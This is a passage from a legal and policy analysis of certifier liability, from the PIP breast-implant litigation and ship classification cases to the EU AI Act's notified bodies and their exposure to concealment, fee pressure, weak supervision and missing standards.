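An injured person can sue a careless certifier even when the regulator lacks the staff to catch it or depends on it too much to close it. After PIP went bankrupt, patients brought claims against surgeons, clinics, PIP's insurer, a public health agency and TÜV Rheinland, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*.

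Suing a certifier is usually harder than suing a manufacturer, because the certifier didn't make the product and has no contract with the injured person. Certifiers have argued that they owe strangers no duty of care, that they share the state's immunity, that their certificates are opinions protected as free speech, and that their contracts limit what they must pay. Each of these defences has worked in some courts and failed in others.

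### Ship inspectors and the duty of care

Classification societies are private bodies that inspect ships and certify that they are sound. In 1986 the *Nicholas H*, carrying metal ores from South America, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the Japanese society NKK first recommended permanent repairs. The shipowner objected to the expense, and the surveyor let the ship sail with temporary ones. It sank about a week later. The law capped the shipowner's liability, so the cargo's owners sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million of their loss.

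In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by four to one that NKK, a classification society, owed the cargo owners no duty of care, even if its surveyor had been careless. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who both bought insurance on that basis. Making classification societies liable would have added another layer of insurance and upset that division of risk. Lord Steyn also feared that societies might refuse to inspect the ships that most needed it.

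The ruling concerned lost property, and English courts have been more generous to people who are physically injured. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was hurt when a home-built light aircraft crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector who certified the aircraft as fit to fly owed the passenger a duty of care. Unlike the cargo owners, the passenger had not agreed to any commercial division of risk.

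Clients do have a contract with the certifier, but it may not help them much. The cruise ship *Sundancer* hit a rock off Canada in 1984, and its owner sued the American Bureau of Shipping for $264 million. The bureau had charged $85,000, and its contract limited its liability. A US appeals court ruled for the bureau in 1993, partly because it reasoned that nobody would have accepted such a large risk for such a small fee. Such a clause doesn't normally bind injured people who aren't party to the contract, but it can prevent a manufacturer that has compensated them from recovering the money from its certifier.

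### What Schmitt requires of a notified body

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, later had them removed, and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The trial court dismissed her claim in 2013 because she had not proved that her implants contained the industrial gel, and it did not accept the risk of a rupture alone as an injury. The appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland owed patients no duty, because its assessment was meant to let PIP sell its products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*, the appeal court also reasoned that extending the contract's protection to patients would have expanded TÜV Rheinland's liability indefinitely.

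The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that the medical devices directive was also meant to protect patients. A notified body generally did not have to make surprise visits, test products or check business records, but it had to act "with all due diligence". If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take the steps needed to decide whether the certificate should stand.

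The court held that national law determines whether a patient can claim damages for a breach of these duties. National courts must treat such claims at least as favourably as similar domestic ones, and must not make them practically impossible to win.

German and French courts then reached opposite results. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, finding that TÜV Rheinland could rely on PIP's documents. Langenbucher explains that in 2020 the same court held that patients had no contractual claim against a notified body but, depending on the facts, might have one in tort (the law of civil wrongs). None of the German claims succeeded. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour and says that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims.

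French courts treated the missing gel purchases as the kind of evidence that *Schmitt* required a notified body to act on. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reasoned that an auditor who noticed them should have made a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud because employees hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that the Cour de cassation upheld this finding of fault in 2023 and repeated in 2024 that a certifier could be liable. But it sent the question of damages in a case with more than 8,500 parties back to an appeal court in Lyon.

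The disagreement is partly about facts. The German appeal court thought PIP's fraud was too sophisticated for TÜV Rheinland to discover with the powers it had. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP forged invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal. But the French criminal investigation found that PIP had deleted its records of buying industrial gel and kept accurate records of buying medical gel. If the French account is right, the auditors needed only to compare two genuine figures to discover the fraud.

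Even in France, patients have to prove more than the certifier's fault. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court admitted claims from 13,456 women but rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not show they had the certified model. The Cour de cassation quashed the award of damages in the case it sent to Lyon because the appeal court had made TÜV Rheinland pay for implants sold from April 2001. The appeal court had itself found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004, so a better audit that November could not have helped women who already had their implants.

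### Immunity borrowed from the state

Governments often can't be sued for how they regulate. In 1973, more than 120 people died after a fire broke out in a lavatory on a Boeing 707 belonging to the Brazilian airline Varig. Varig and victims' families argued that US officials had carelessly approved the aircraft in 1958 although its waste bin did not meet the fire rules. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them. Congress had kept the government immune from claims over "discretionary" decisions, and the aviation agency's decision to check only a sample of manufacturers' work was discretionary.

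This immunity has limits. Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, the Supreme Court allowed a family to sue over a polio vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without receiving the required test data, because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific rule. A public certifier therefore has less immunity the more precisely the law specifies what it must check.

Private certifiers have had less success claiming the state's protection. After an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 crashed in San Francisco in 2013, Boeing argued that passengers' claims belonged in federal court because it had acted under a federal officer when it certified the aircraft for the FAA. An appeals court rejected that argument in *Lu Junhong v. Boeing* (2015), reasoning that a company that certifies its own compliance is still a regulated company, even if the regulator has delegated the task to it.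 Although Boeing was not claiming immunity, the court's reasoning would make such a claim harder too.

The leading European case concerns RINA, the Genoa-based group that also certified the garment factory in Karachi. RINA inspected and certified the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* on behalf of Panama, where the ship was registered. The ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and victims' relatives sued RINA in Genoa, and it claimed Panama's immunity from foreign courts.

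The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in case C-641/18, that acting for a state does not by itself give a certifier immunity. RINA would be immune only if it had used public powers, meaning powers that private parties don't have. As the court understood the arrangement, RINA inspected the ship for a fee under a private contract and checked it against rules that others had written. The judges in Genoa still had to confirm this, and deciding that they could hear the case would not settle whether RINA had been careless.

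Victims may still be compensated when the law treats a certifier as part of the state. Langenbucher points out that a German TÜV company exercises public authority when it carries out compulsory car inspections, so an injured person claims against the state. When it certifies products as a notified body, it acts privately and the state doesn't pay. But claims against the German state are also difficult, because courts have often found that an official duty protected the public in general and not the person who was hurt.

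### Ratings as opinions

Rating agencies long argued that a rating was an opinion, like a newspaper editorial, and that the US Constitution's First Amendment protected it. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 1999, when a Colorado school district sued Moody's over unfavourable comments on its bonds. The district had not hired Moody's to rate them.

A rating agency is less like a newspaper when the issuer pays for the rating and the agency helps design the investment. In 2009 a New York judge held that the First Amendment did not protect ratings supplied only to a select group of investors. CalPERS, a large Californian pension fund, sued over ratings of similar private investments and settled with S&P for $125 million and Moody's for $130 million. In 2014 an Australian appeals court went further and held S&P liable to town councils that had bought a complex product the agency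 had rated AAA.

Since 1982, a rule made by US securities regulators had also exempted recognised rating agencies from a strict form of liability. Under it, accountants and other experts who consent to have their work included in the prospectus for a public sale of securities can be liable to investors if that work is misleading, unless they prove that they investigated reasonably.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed the exemption. It declared ratings commercial in character and said that agencies should face the same liability standards as auditors. The act also made securities-fraud claims against agencies easier to begin, by letting investors allege that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate. Langenbucher notes that this change has had limited effect in practice. In the EU, a 2013 law lets investors and issuers claim damages from a rating agency, but only for intentional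 or grossly negligent breaches.

### What liability does to certifiers

The main argument for liability is that it makes certifiers pay for the harm their carelessness causes. Suppose an extra test costs €20,000 and lowers the chance of certifying a dangerous product from 2 to 1 per cent. If such a product would cause €10 million of harm, the test prevents €100,000 of harm on average. Liability for negligence gives the certifier a financial reason to run the test, which it could otherwise skip to save €20,000.

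Even after the test, the remaining 1 per cent chance amounts to another €100,000 of expected harm. A careful certifier would not have to pay for this under a negligence rule, but it would under strict liability, so a certifier that normally charged €50,000 might have to triple its fee or refuse the product. Some scholars nevertheless favour strict liability for financial gatekeepers, with a cap on what they can owe.

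Opponents of liability expect certifiers to refuse risky clients, demand useless paperwork or leave the market. The immediate reaction to the new liability under Dodd-Frank supports this prediction. In July 2010 the large agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings in prospectuses. Regulators required prospectuses for bonds backed by car loans and similar debts to disclose ratings, so new public sales of these bonds stopped. Within days the Securities and Exchange Commission said it would not act against issuers that left the ratings out, and later extended this relief indefinitely. The agencies kept rating bonds without taking on the new liability.

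Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) found that rating agencies also rated corporate bonds lower after the Act. The agencies gave more low ratings to companies that did not default, and investors reacted less to downgrades. This looks more like defensive caution than better analysis. But the Act also increased public supervision of the agencies, so liability may not have caused the whole change.

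Financial auditors are a more encouraging example. In the United States, they face stricter liability for the accounts a company uses when it first sells shares than for its later annual accounts. Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg (2008) found that auditors charged more to audit the first-sale accounts, and that those accounts were more conservative. Auditors had long-established standards for a careful audit, which may be why they responded with better work as well as higher fees.

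Insurance should make large claims less likely to ruin a certifier, but it also weakens the incentive to be careful unless insurers charge careless certifiers more. TÜV Rheinland (2026) set aside €216 million for pending court cases in its 2025 accounts, almost as much as its pre-tax profit of €218.9 million. It also recorded a claim of €216 million on its insurers, so the cases had no net effect on that year's profit. The company's discussion of its earnings does not attribute the sum to PIP, but the accounts show that a large certifier can insure against claims of this size. A small one might not be able to afford the premiums.

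This evidence favors a negligence rule with clear duties, such as the duty to follow up signs of a defect. A certifier can meet that duty without guaranteeing the product.

### Suing over a certified AI system

The AI Act doesn't give injured people a right to claim damages. Article 31(9) requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance, unless the member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. Langenbucher argues that it is unclear whether this insurance must cover claims by injured people or only claims by the AI provider, and thinks the second more likely. Either way, requiring insurance doesn't give injured people a right to sue, so they would still have to rely on national law, as PIP's patients did, and the outcome could differ between countries.

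*Schmitt* would probably help such a claimant. The AI Act expressly aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a notified body would struggle to argue that its work served only the provider. The claimant would still have to show what evidence the body had ignored and that acting on it would have prevented the harm. People harmed by Annex III systems that providers assess themselves will have no notified body to sue.

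The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in October 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove that providers and users of AI were at fault for damage it caused. Its withdrawal does little to weaken the case against certifiers because, as Langenbucher notes, the directive would not have covered them.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, and a court may presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence. Importers, some distributors and companies that substantially modify a product can also be liable, but a notified body can't, because it doesn't make or supply the product.

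The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't compensate for discrimination or financial loss alone. Suppose a certified face-recognition system wrongly identifies a shopper as a thief, and the shopper loses a job as a result. Unless the shopper also suffers a harm the directive covers, such as a recognised psychological illness, they can't use it to claim against the provider, and a claim against the notified body would depend on national law.

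Langenbucher opposes strict liability for AI certifiers. Experts still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means, so a certifier can't know in advance what a court will require. Its access to the model and data may cover only one narrow issue, while the public assumes it has checked the whole system. Strict liability might also lead it to demand excessive precautions. These are good reasons not to make an AI certifier guarantee a system's safety, but they don't justify protecting a certifier from liability if it ignored a failed test in its own files.

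### Shields for developers that pass

Some American proposals would use certification to protect developers from legal claims. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have the state license private organisations to certify AI developers. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The policy analyst Dean Ball also proposed in 2025 that developers who voluntarily submit to a licensed private body be protected from claims over customers' misuse of their models.

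The legal shield is meant to reward developers for getting certified. If a certificate reduced their legal risk, developers might accept outside checks that the law doesn't require and share more information. A legislature could also withdraw the shield from a developer that deceived its verifier.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a medical device blocks most state-law claims that its design was unsafe. Devices cleared because they resemble older ones don't get this protection. The DePuy hip was cleared this way, and its maker, Johnson & Johnson, agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of patients' claims. If the hip had gone through full approval, most of those claims might have failed, though the stricter review might also have kept it off the market.

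The AI proposals would attach a similar benefit to a private verifier's decision instead of the FDA's. Developers would then have more reason to shop for a lenient verifier, since it could offer legal protection as well as a certificate. Injured people might have nobody to sue if the verifier owed them no duty of care. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of American plans, warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. A court can take that weakness into account if a certificate is only one piece of evidence that the developer was careful, but not if the certificate ends the case.

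### Acting for the Commission

The RINA judgment suggests that a notified body assessing an AI system on the European Commission's behalf couldn't gain immunity just by arguing that the assessment was the Commission's own act. If the body only tested the system against existing rules for a fee, its work would look much like RINA's inspection of the ferry. It would have a stronger claim to be using public powers if it could itself order a provider to hand over information or keep a system off the market.

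But the RINA case concerned a foreign state's immunity. Under the EU's treaties, the EU must compensate for damage its institutions cause, and only its own courts can hear the claim. A notified body could therefore argue that an injured person should sue the EU in Luxembourg instead of suing the body at home. To win there, the claimant would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, which is harder than proving ordinary carelessness. The question is unsettled, and even if the Commission and the notified body agreed by contract who would pay, their agreement might not bind the injured person.

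## How exposed the AI Act's notified bodies are

No notified body has yet had to assess a high-risk system under the AI Act, so there is no record of certificates to judge. The table therefore gives rough estimates of how exposed these bodies are to each mechanism, based on the legal text, the preparations so far and the history of similar certifiers. "High" means that the Act does little to stop the mechanism, "medium" that it offers a defence that may go unused, and "low" that a clear rule mostly prevents it. The ratings cover only biometric systems and AI in regulated products, because providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves.

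| Mechanism | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking documents instead of products | Medium | Notified bodies can test systems and data sets but often don't have to |
| Concealment by the provider | High | A body can examine the model itself only as a last resort |
| Software updates that escape review | Medium | Some changes need the body's approval, but the provider has to report them |
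| Fees from the certified company | High, or medium if the Commission assigns the work | Providers normally choose and pay their notified body |
| Certifiers that advise their clients | Low | Article 31 bans consultancy that conflicts with a body's independence |
| Weak supervision | High | Many countries were late in appointing a supervisor |
| Misjudged hazards and unsuitable tests | High for now | The only harmonised standard covers company procedures |
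| Little liability to injured people | Medium | Claims depend on national law |

### What a notified body can examine

The assessment in Annex VII, in the version the European Commission publishes, starts with the provider's quality management procedures. The provider sends these to a notified body, along with a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each system. The body checks the procedures against Article 17 of the Act. If the provider later wants to change the procedures or add a system to the list, it has to tell the body, which decides whether to reassess.

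The provider also applies for an assessment of each system it wants to sell. The notified body reads the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the data sets the provider used to train, validate and test the system. This access can be remote, through a software interface. It is limited to what the body needs for its task, and a provider could dispute how much that is.

Notified bodies must accept simplified documentation from smaller companies. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended this option to companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. A body that finds the simplified documentation inadequate can still demand further evidence or tests.

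A notified body must run adequate tests itself if the provider's own tests don't satisfy it. This is stronger than the old rule for medical devices, under which product tests were generally optional. But the duty applies only when the body is dissatisfied, and a body that trusts its client or has a long queue of applications will probably be more easily satisfied.

Testing also requires suitable data. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper on AI in medical devices, says that notified bodies will need access to manufacturers' data that complies with privacy law, and sometimes independent data sets. A provider's test data can share the faults of its training data. If both came from the same two hospitals, a system might do well in the test but badly at other hospitals.

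The independent data set also has to be large enough. Suppose a provider reports that its face-recognition system fails to recognise 1 per cent of people in every ethnic group, but the true figure for one group is 3 per cent. A notified body that tests 100 people from that group has a 19 per cent chance of seeing no more than one error, which would be consistent with the provider's report. If it tests 1,000, it should see about 30 errors instead of the expected 10, and would almost certainly notice the difference. But collecting 1,000 suitable photographs for each group costs much more than reading the provider's report.

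After issuing a certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits. It can enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, and can run additional tests. Annex VII doesn't say how often these audits must happen and doesn't mention unannounced ones. TÜV Rheinland's announced visits to PIP, about once a year, would have met these requirements. An office visit is also likely to reveal less about software than a factory visit reveals about implants, since most of the evidence is on servers. The exposure is only medium because the notified body can check more than documents, and the European Court's ruling in *Schmitt* suggests that it may have to do so if it sees signs of a problem.

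### The data-set powers that almost disappeared

Notified bodies nearly lost some of these powers over AI in regulated products. The Commission's draft of the amendment removed references to the parts of Annex VII covering data sets, further tests and access to the model. BSI (2026), a certification group with a notified body in the Netherlands, complained that bodies assessing these products would "no longer be allowed to review or test datasets". It warned that bias and gaps in the data might go undetected.

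BSI sells such assessments and stood to lose work, but anyone could check its complaint against the draft. The final Article 43(3) restored all the references BSI had asked for, which were to points 4.3, 4.4, 4.5 and part of 4.6 of Annex VII. Under the restored part of point 4.6, if a system's training data fail the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, and the notified body has to explain what was wrong with the data.

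Under the rules, a notified body can examine the data behind an AI-controlled medical device as thoroughly as the data behind a face-recognition system. Whether it does depends on its staff, its time and its willingness to displease a client.

### Hiding a defect from a notified body

A dishonest provider benefits most from the limits on access to the model. A notified body can examine the model and its parameters (the numbers set during training) only if it needs to and has exhausted all other reasonable means. It must give reasons for its request, and trade secret laws still apply.

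These conditions on access to the model are understandable, because it may be a company's most valuable asset. But they work only if the notified body knows it has an unanswered question, and a certifier that has been deceived thinks it already has the answer. Regulators had no obvious reason to look inside Volkswagen's software while the cars were passing the official test.

Access to data sets helps only if the provider hands over the real ones, and it could remove embarrassing records first. To detect this, a notified body might compare the data set with the provider's storage and training logs, much as an auditor could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its output. Annex VII requires the provider to share "all necessary information", which ought to include such logs, but doesn't require the body to make the comparison. The provider could also train its system on the photographs that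 certifiers commonly use for testing, which a notified body could counter by testing with photographs it has never published.

Under the Act, a company that gives a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher. This penalty doesn't cover a provider that stays silent about a failed test nobody asked about. Leaving required information out of the technical documentation breaks a different rule, but someone has to discover the omission.

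Sometimes the provider doesn't know about the defect either, because it built its system on another company's model. Under the amended Act, the supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, and authorities can fine them if they don't. But the notified body isn't a party to this agreement. If the supplier won't say what data it used, the body may be unable to find out, even when the provider discloses everything it knows. The Act also requires a developer to help another company that turns its AI system into a high-risk one, but the developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be used that way.

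### Updates after certification

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful after its first safety assessment, and software providers can change their products far more often than aircraft manufacturers can. Point 4.7 of Annex VII requires the provider of a certified system to report any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose to the notified body that issued the certificate. That body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

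This rule would cover a change like Boeing's if the company recognised its importance. But the provider is the first to judge which changes matter. An engineer who adjusts a face-recognition system to work better in poor light may not realise that it now makes more mistakes with one group of people. The provider would then have no reason to report the update, and the notified body might not learn of it until the next audit.

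Article 43(3) doesn't apply point 4.7 to AI in regulated products. Changes to those systems mainly follow each product's own law, although the provider still has to report changes in its quality management system. Product laws often require approval of important design changes, so this isn't necessarily a gap. But those laws were mostly written for products that change every few years, and a notified body that can handle two design changes a year may struggle with a new version every two weeks.

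Software has one advantage over implants. An auditor can calculate a digital fingerprint of the certified version and check whether a copy on sale is identical, which is impossible with a batch of silicone gel. This works if customers install the software on their own machines. If the provider runs it on its own servers, outsiders see only its answers, and the notified body has to repeat its tests or obtain access to the servers. Annex VII requires the certificate to contain the data needed to identify the system, but doesn't specify a fingerprint.

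### Independence rules that leave out the fee

The independence rules are stricter on other conflicts than on fees. According to the European Commission's *Article 31* page, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that conflicts with their independence.

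These rules address a problem from the mortgage-bond market, where rating agencies helped banks design the products they then rated. The remaining risk is that a certifier's parent group might own a separate company that advises AI providers. Article 31 doesn't expressly mention sister companies, so a notifying authority would have to examine whether the certifier was really independent.

Article 31 doesn't specify who pays for an assessment or how notified bodies should pay their assessors. The EU's 2008 template for product laws forbids bodies from linking the pay of managers and assessors to the number of assessments or their results, but Article 31 contains no such provision. It does require procedures to safeguard impartiality. A careful authority could insist that these include a ban on bonuses for issuing certificates, though others might not think to do so.

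In the ordinary procedure, the provider applies to "a notified body of their choice" and pays it. The provider can't apply to several bodies at once, but as with other products, this ban doesn't cover informal enquiries. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers.

The pressure may be greater for AI in regulated products, because the same notified body usually assesses both the product and the AI inside it. Suppose a manufacturer pays a body €1 million a year to certify its medical devices, and one device contains a questionable AI component. Refusing to certify that component could cost the body the entire €1 million a year. A shortage of notified bodies may protect it in the first years, since a client that left would have to wait for another body. The exposure is still high because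 this protection would disappear as more bodies entered the market.

### When the Commission hands out the work

The amendment breaks part of this link for a small group of systems. Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, is responsible for assessing the high-risk systems it supervises before they go on sale, if they need a third-party assessment. It supervises many systems that a developer has built on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

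This arrangement mostly excludes AI in regulated products, and biometric systems are the only other high-risk systems that may need a notified body. The arrangement will therefore probably apply mainly to products such as an emotion-recognition system that a large developer has built on its own model, or a face-recognition feature on a very large social network.

The Commission must entrust the assessment to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays the costs directly to the body. If the body performs badly, the Commission can withdraw the task "with immediate effect". The FAA, by contrast, has been slow to dismiss individual designees.

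If the Commission picks the body, the provider can't shop for a lenient one, and a body that refuses certification no longer loses the client to a rival. That removes much of the pressure on the body, even though the provider still pays it. But the article's final text doesn't say how the Commission should choose, though BSI had asked for transparent selection criteria. If the Commission accepted the provider's preferred body, the old incentives would return. A body might also go easy on a large technology company in the hope of winning other business from it.

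BSI also complained that the draft left the purpose of these assessments unclear. It wondered whether notified bodies would carry out full assessments, run particular tests or only give advice. Under the final text, the assessments must verify that a system complies with the Act and may be sold, which sounds like a full assessment, but the text doesn't specify how they relate to the usual certificates.

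The AI Office has much stronger investigative powers than a notified body. It can inspect and seal premises, copy records, and order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. Article 75(1e) doesn't say that a notified body working for the Commission can use these powers. If it can't, it may have to ask the AI Office for help when a provider refuses access. On this route, exposure to payment is medium because the outcome depends on how the Commission appoints the bodies.

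### Countries without a notifying authority

Each member state had to designate a notifying authority by 2 August 2025. Many missed the deadline, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. The position on 17 June 2026 was as follows.

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Had designated both notifying and market surveillance authorities | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
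| Had proposals pending, had made an announcement or had appointed only one kind of authority | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Had designated neither | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Some countries have probably made progress since then. Poland's lower house had passed its law six days earlier. But in September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) still described member states as building their enforcement systems. The delays matter more in Germany, home to the TÜV companies, and the Netherlands, home to BSI's notified body. Neither country had completed its legislation by June.

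Cyprus, Denmark and Malta gave the job to an authority that also carries out market surveillance, and Germany plans to do the same. Such an authority would quickly learn if products certified by one of its notified bodies caused trouble. But it might be reluctant to publicise a dangerous product if doing so revealed that it had designated a bad certifier. Hungary instead chose its national accreditation authority, which has experience of assessing certifiers but not necessarily of AI.

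Probably no country has designated a notified body under the AI Act yet. Team-NB, the association of medical-device certifiers, expects designation procedures to begin only after further EU and national legislation, perhaps in early 2027. This is an interested party's forecast, not an official count. Under the amendment, bodies can apply at any time, so one of the nine countries with a notifying authority could already have designated one.

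A notifying authority with qualified staff and good procedures could still supervise poorly. In medical devices, joint assessments by foreign experts exposed faults that national authorities had overlooked, but the AI Act doesn't generally require joint assessments. Article 37 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*) requires the Commission to investigate where there are reasons to doubt a body's competence, but someone has to notice those reasons first. The Commission also plans guidelines on competence and designation, according to a document published by IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments.

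### Interim powers and the January 2028 deadline

To avoid a shortage of notified bodies, the amendment lets those already approved under a regulated product's own law assess the AI in that product before they are designated under the AI Act. The authority that approved them must have checked their independence, integrity and competence when it did so.

BSI pointed out a problem with this condition when it commented on the draft. Authorities that approved medical-device certifiers before the AI Act existed checked whether their staff understood medical devices, not AI. The final text kept the condition and treats the earlier approval as evidence that a body meets it. Few bodies may be able to use the interim power if authorities read this strictly, but a loose reading could let bodies certify AI without anyone having tested their knowledge of it.

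The interim power may also end too early. According to the amendment's recitals, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. But the high-risk rules for AI in products don't apply until 2 August 2028. On this reading, the power would expire six months before manufacturers needed it, and would be useful only for early assessments.

Article 43(3) itself only requires the bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. It sets no end date for the power, and recitals aren't binding. A body that had applied on time could argue that it may continue until the authority decides. Authorities might welcome that argument if certification would otherwise halt. But bodies in the countries with the slowest authorities would then work longest without anyone having checked their competence in AI.

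The interim power covers only AI in regulated products, not biometric systems. The rules for biometric systems apply from 2 December 2027. If designation begins in early 2027, authorities will have less than a year to approve bodies for biometrics, and those bodies will still have to assess the systems. Demand may be modest at first because of the exemption for systems already on the market.

Team-NB feared that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the Act and delay new products (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). More recently, the association predicted bottlenecks and "a failed implementation" for medical devices. Its members sell conformity assessments and would benefit from quick, cheap designation. In 2025 they wanted authorities to use existing approval systems, and asked officials to consider compensating them for rising costs. The prediction is still plausible, because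 the medical-device regulation produced a long queue under similar conditions.

The amendment tries to speed up designation by letting bodies apply once for approval under both the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law provides for it. BSI says the medical-device regulation doesn't. It wants authorities to treat AI as an extension of a body's existing approval and check only its AI skills. That would save time and is reasonable as long as the check is thorough.

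A new list of codes should help authorities decide which skills to check. Separate codes cover, for example, face recognition at a distance and AI that processes images, text or sound, so a body approved for medical-image software would not automatically be approved for a chatbot. But all generative AI falls under one code, and another covers "other emerging AI technologies", including AI agents. An authority would probably struggle to establish a body's competence in a category defined mostly by being new.

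### One standard, and it covers the company

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026. By then, only one harmonised standard existed.

That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems for companies that provide AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. If a company follows the standard, its quality management system can now be presumed to comply with the Act.

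The standard gives notified bodies a common basis for auditing a company's procedures, the kind of audit PIP passed for years. It doesn't specify how accurate or robust an AI system has to be. The provider of a biometric system also can't avoid a notified body by following this standard, because that would take standards covering the requirements for the system itself.

Even without further standards, a notified body can measure a lot. It can count a system's errors, compare them between groups of people, check whether the system keeps the required logs, and try to fool it with altered images. Face recognition is relatively easy to test, because engineers have long had ways to measure false matches and missed ones. Emotion recognition is harder to test, because a tester can't be sure what the person in a photograph was feeling.

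The hard part for a notified body is deciding whether a result is good enough. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and what is appropriate depends on how people will use the system. Suppose a face-recognition system wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. A shopping centre that uses it to compare 50,000 visitors a day with a list of ten banned people will wrongly flag about 50 visitors a day. If the list grows to 1,000 people, it will wrongly flag about 4,800. An assessor who looked only at the error rate, however accurately a laboratory had measured it, would miss this difference, much as the Class 0 tests missed the core of the cladding panels.

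Two honest bodies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system. That makes certifier shopping more rewarding, so the lack of standards also worsens the payment problem. Team-NB expects assessments to be more complex without standards, which would add to the workload just as the new bodies are getting started. VDE describes a draft standard, prEN 18285, that would set out the stages of an assessment and the evidence required for each part of the Act. That should make assessments more consistent, even if it doesn't settle how many errors are acceptable.

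Providers also have a lot of influence over how dangerous their systems are considered to be. Under the amended Act, an AI component of a product counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and according to the recitals, the provider determines that purpose. A component also counts if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose. But the provider is usually the first to judge what would happen if it failed, as Boeing was with MCAS. A mistake at that stage could mean that no notified body ever assesses the system.

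### Using AI to review the file

Notified bodies have begun to use AI in their own work. At a 2026 conference in Lisbon held by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, speakers discussed using it to help with conformity assessments. The lawyer Erik Vollebregt said this was happening as certifiers faced a backlog and tried to cut costs. A year earlier, officials at the society's Brussels conference had cautioned that the tools still made errors and that people needed to check the results, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Euro Convergence*.

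AI could make document reviews much better, which would help a body with too few specialists. A program can compare every figure in a file of several thousand pages, including numbers in different chapters that a tired assessor would never check against each other.

AI would help notified bodies read documents, but if it makes reading cheaper while independent tests remain expensive, a body under pressure to save money has even more reason to rely on the applicant's file. Manufacturers also use AI to prepare their applications, so files may become more consistent without the products becoming any safer. A dishonest provider could run its file through similar software first and correct any contradictions it finds.

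A further problem arises if a notified body uses a model made by the company it is assessing, or one closely related to it. The reviewing model might share the blind spots of the system under review, and the provider would know better than anyone how to write a file that its own model would approve. The speakers in Lisbon said whoever uses the technology remains responsible for the accuracy of its output. Article 31 requires competent staff and independence from the provider, but has no specific rule about the software a notified body uses to reach its decisions.

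## How exposed auditors of frontier AI developers are

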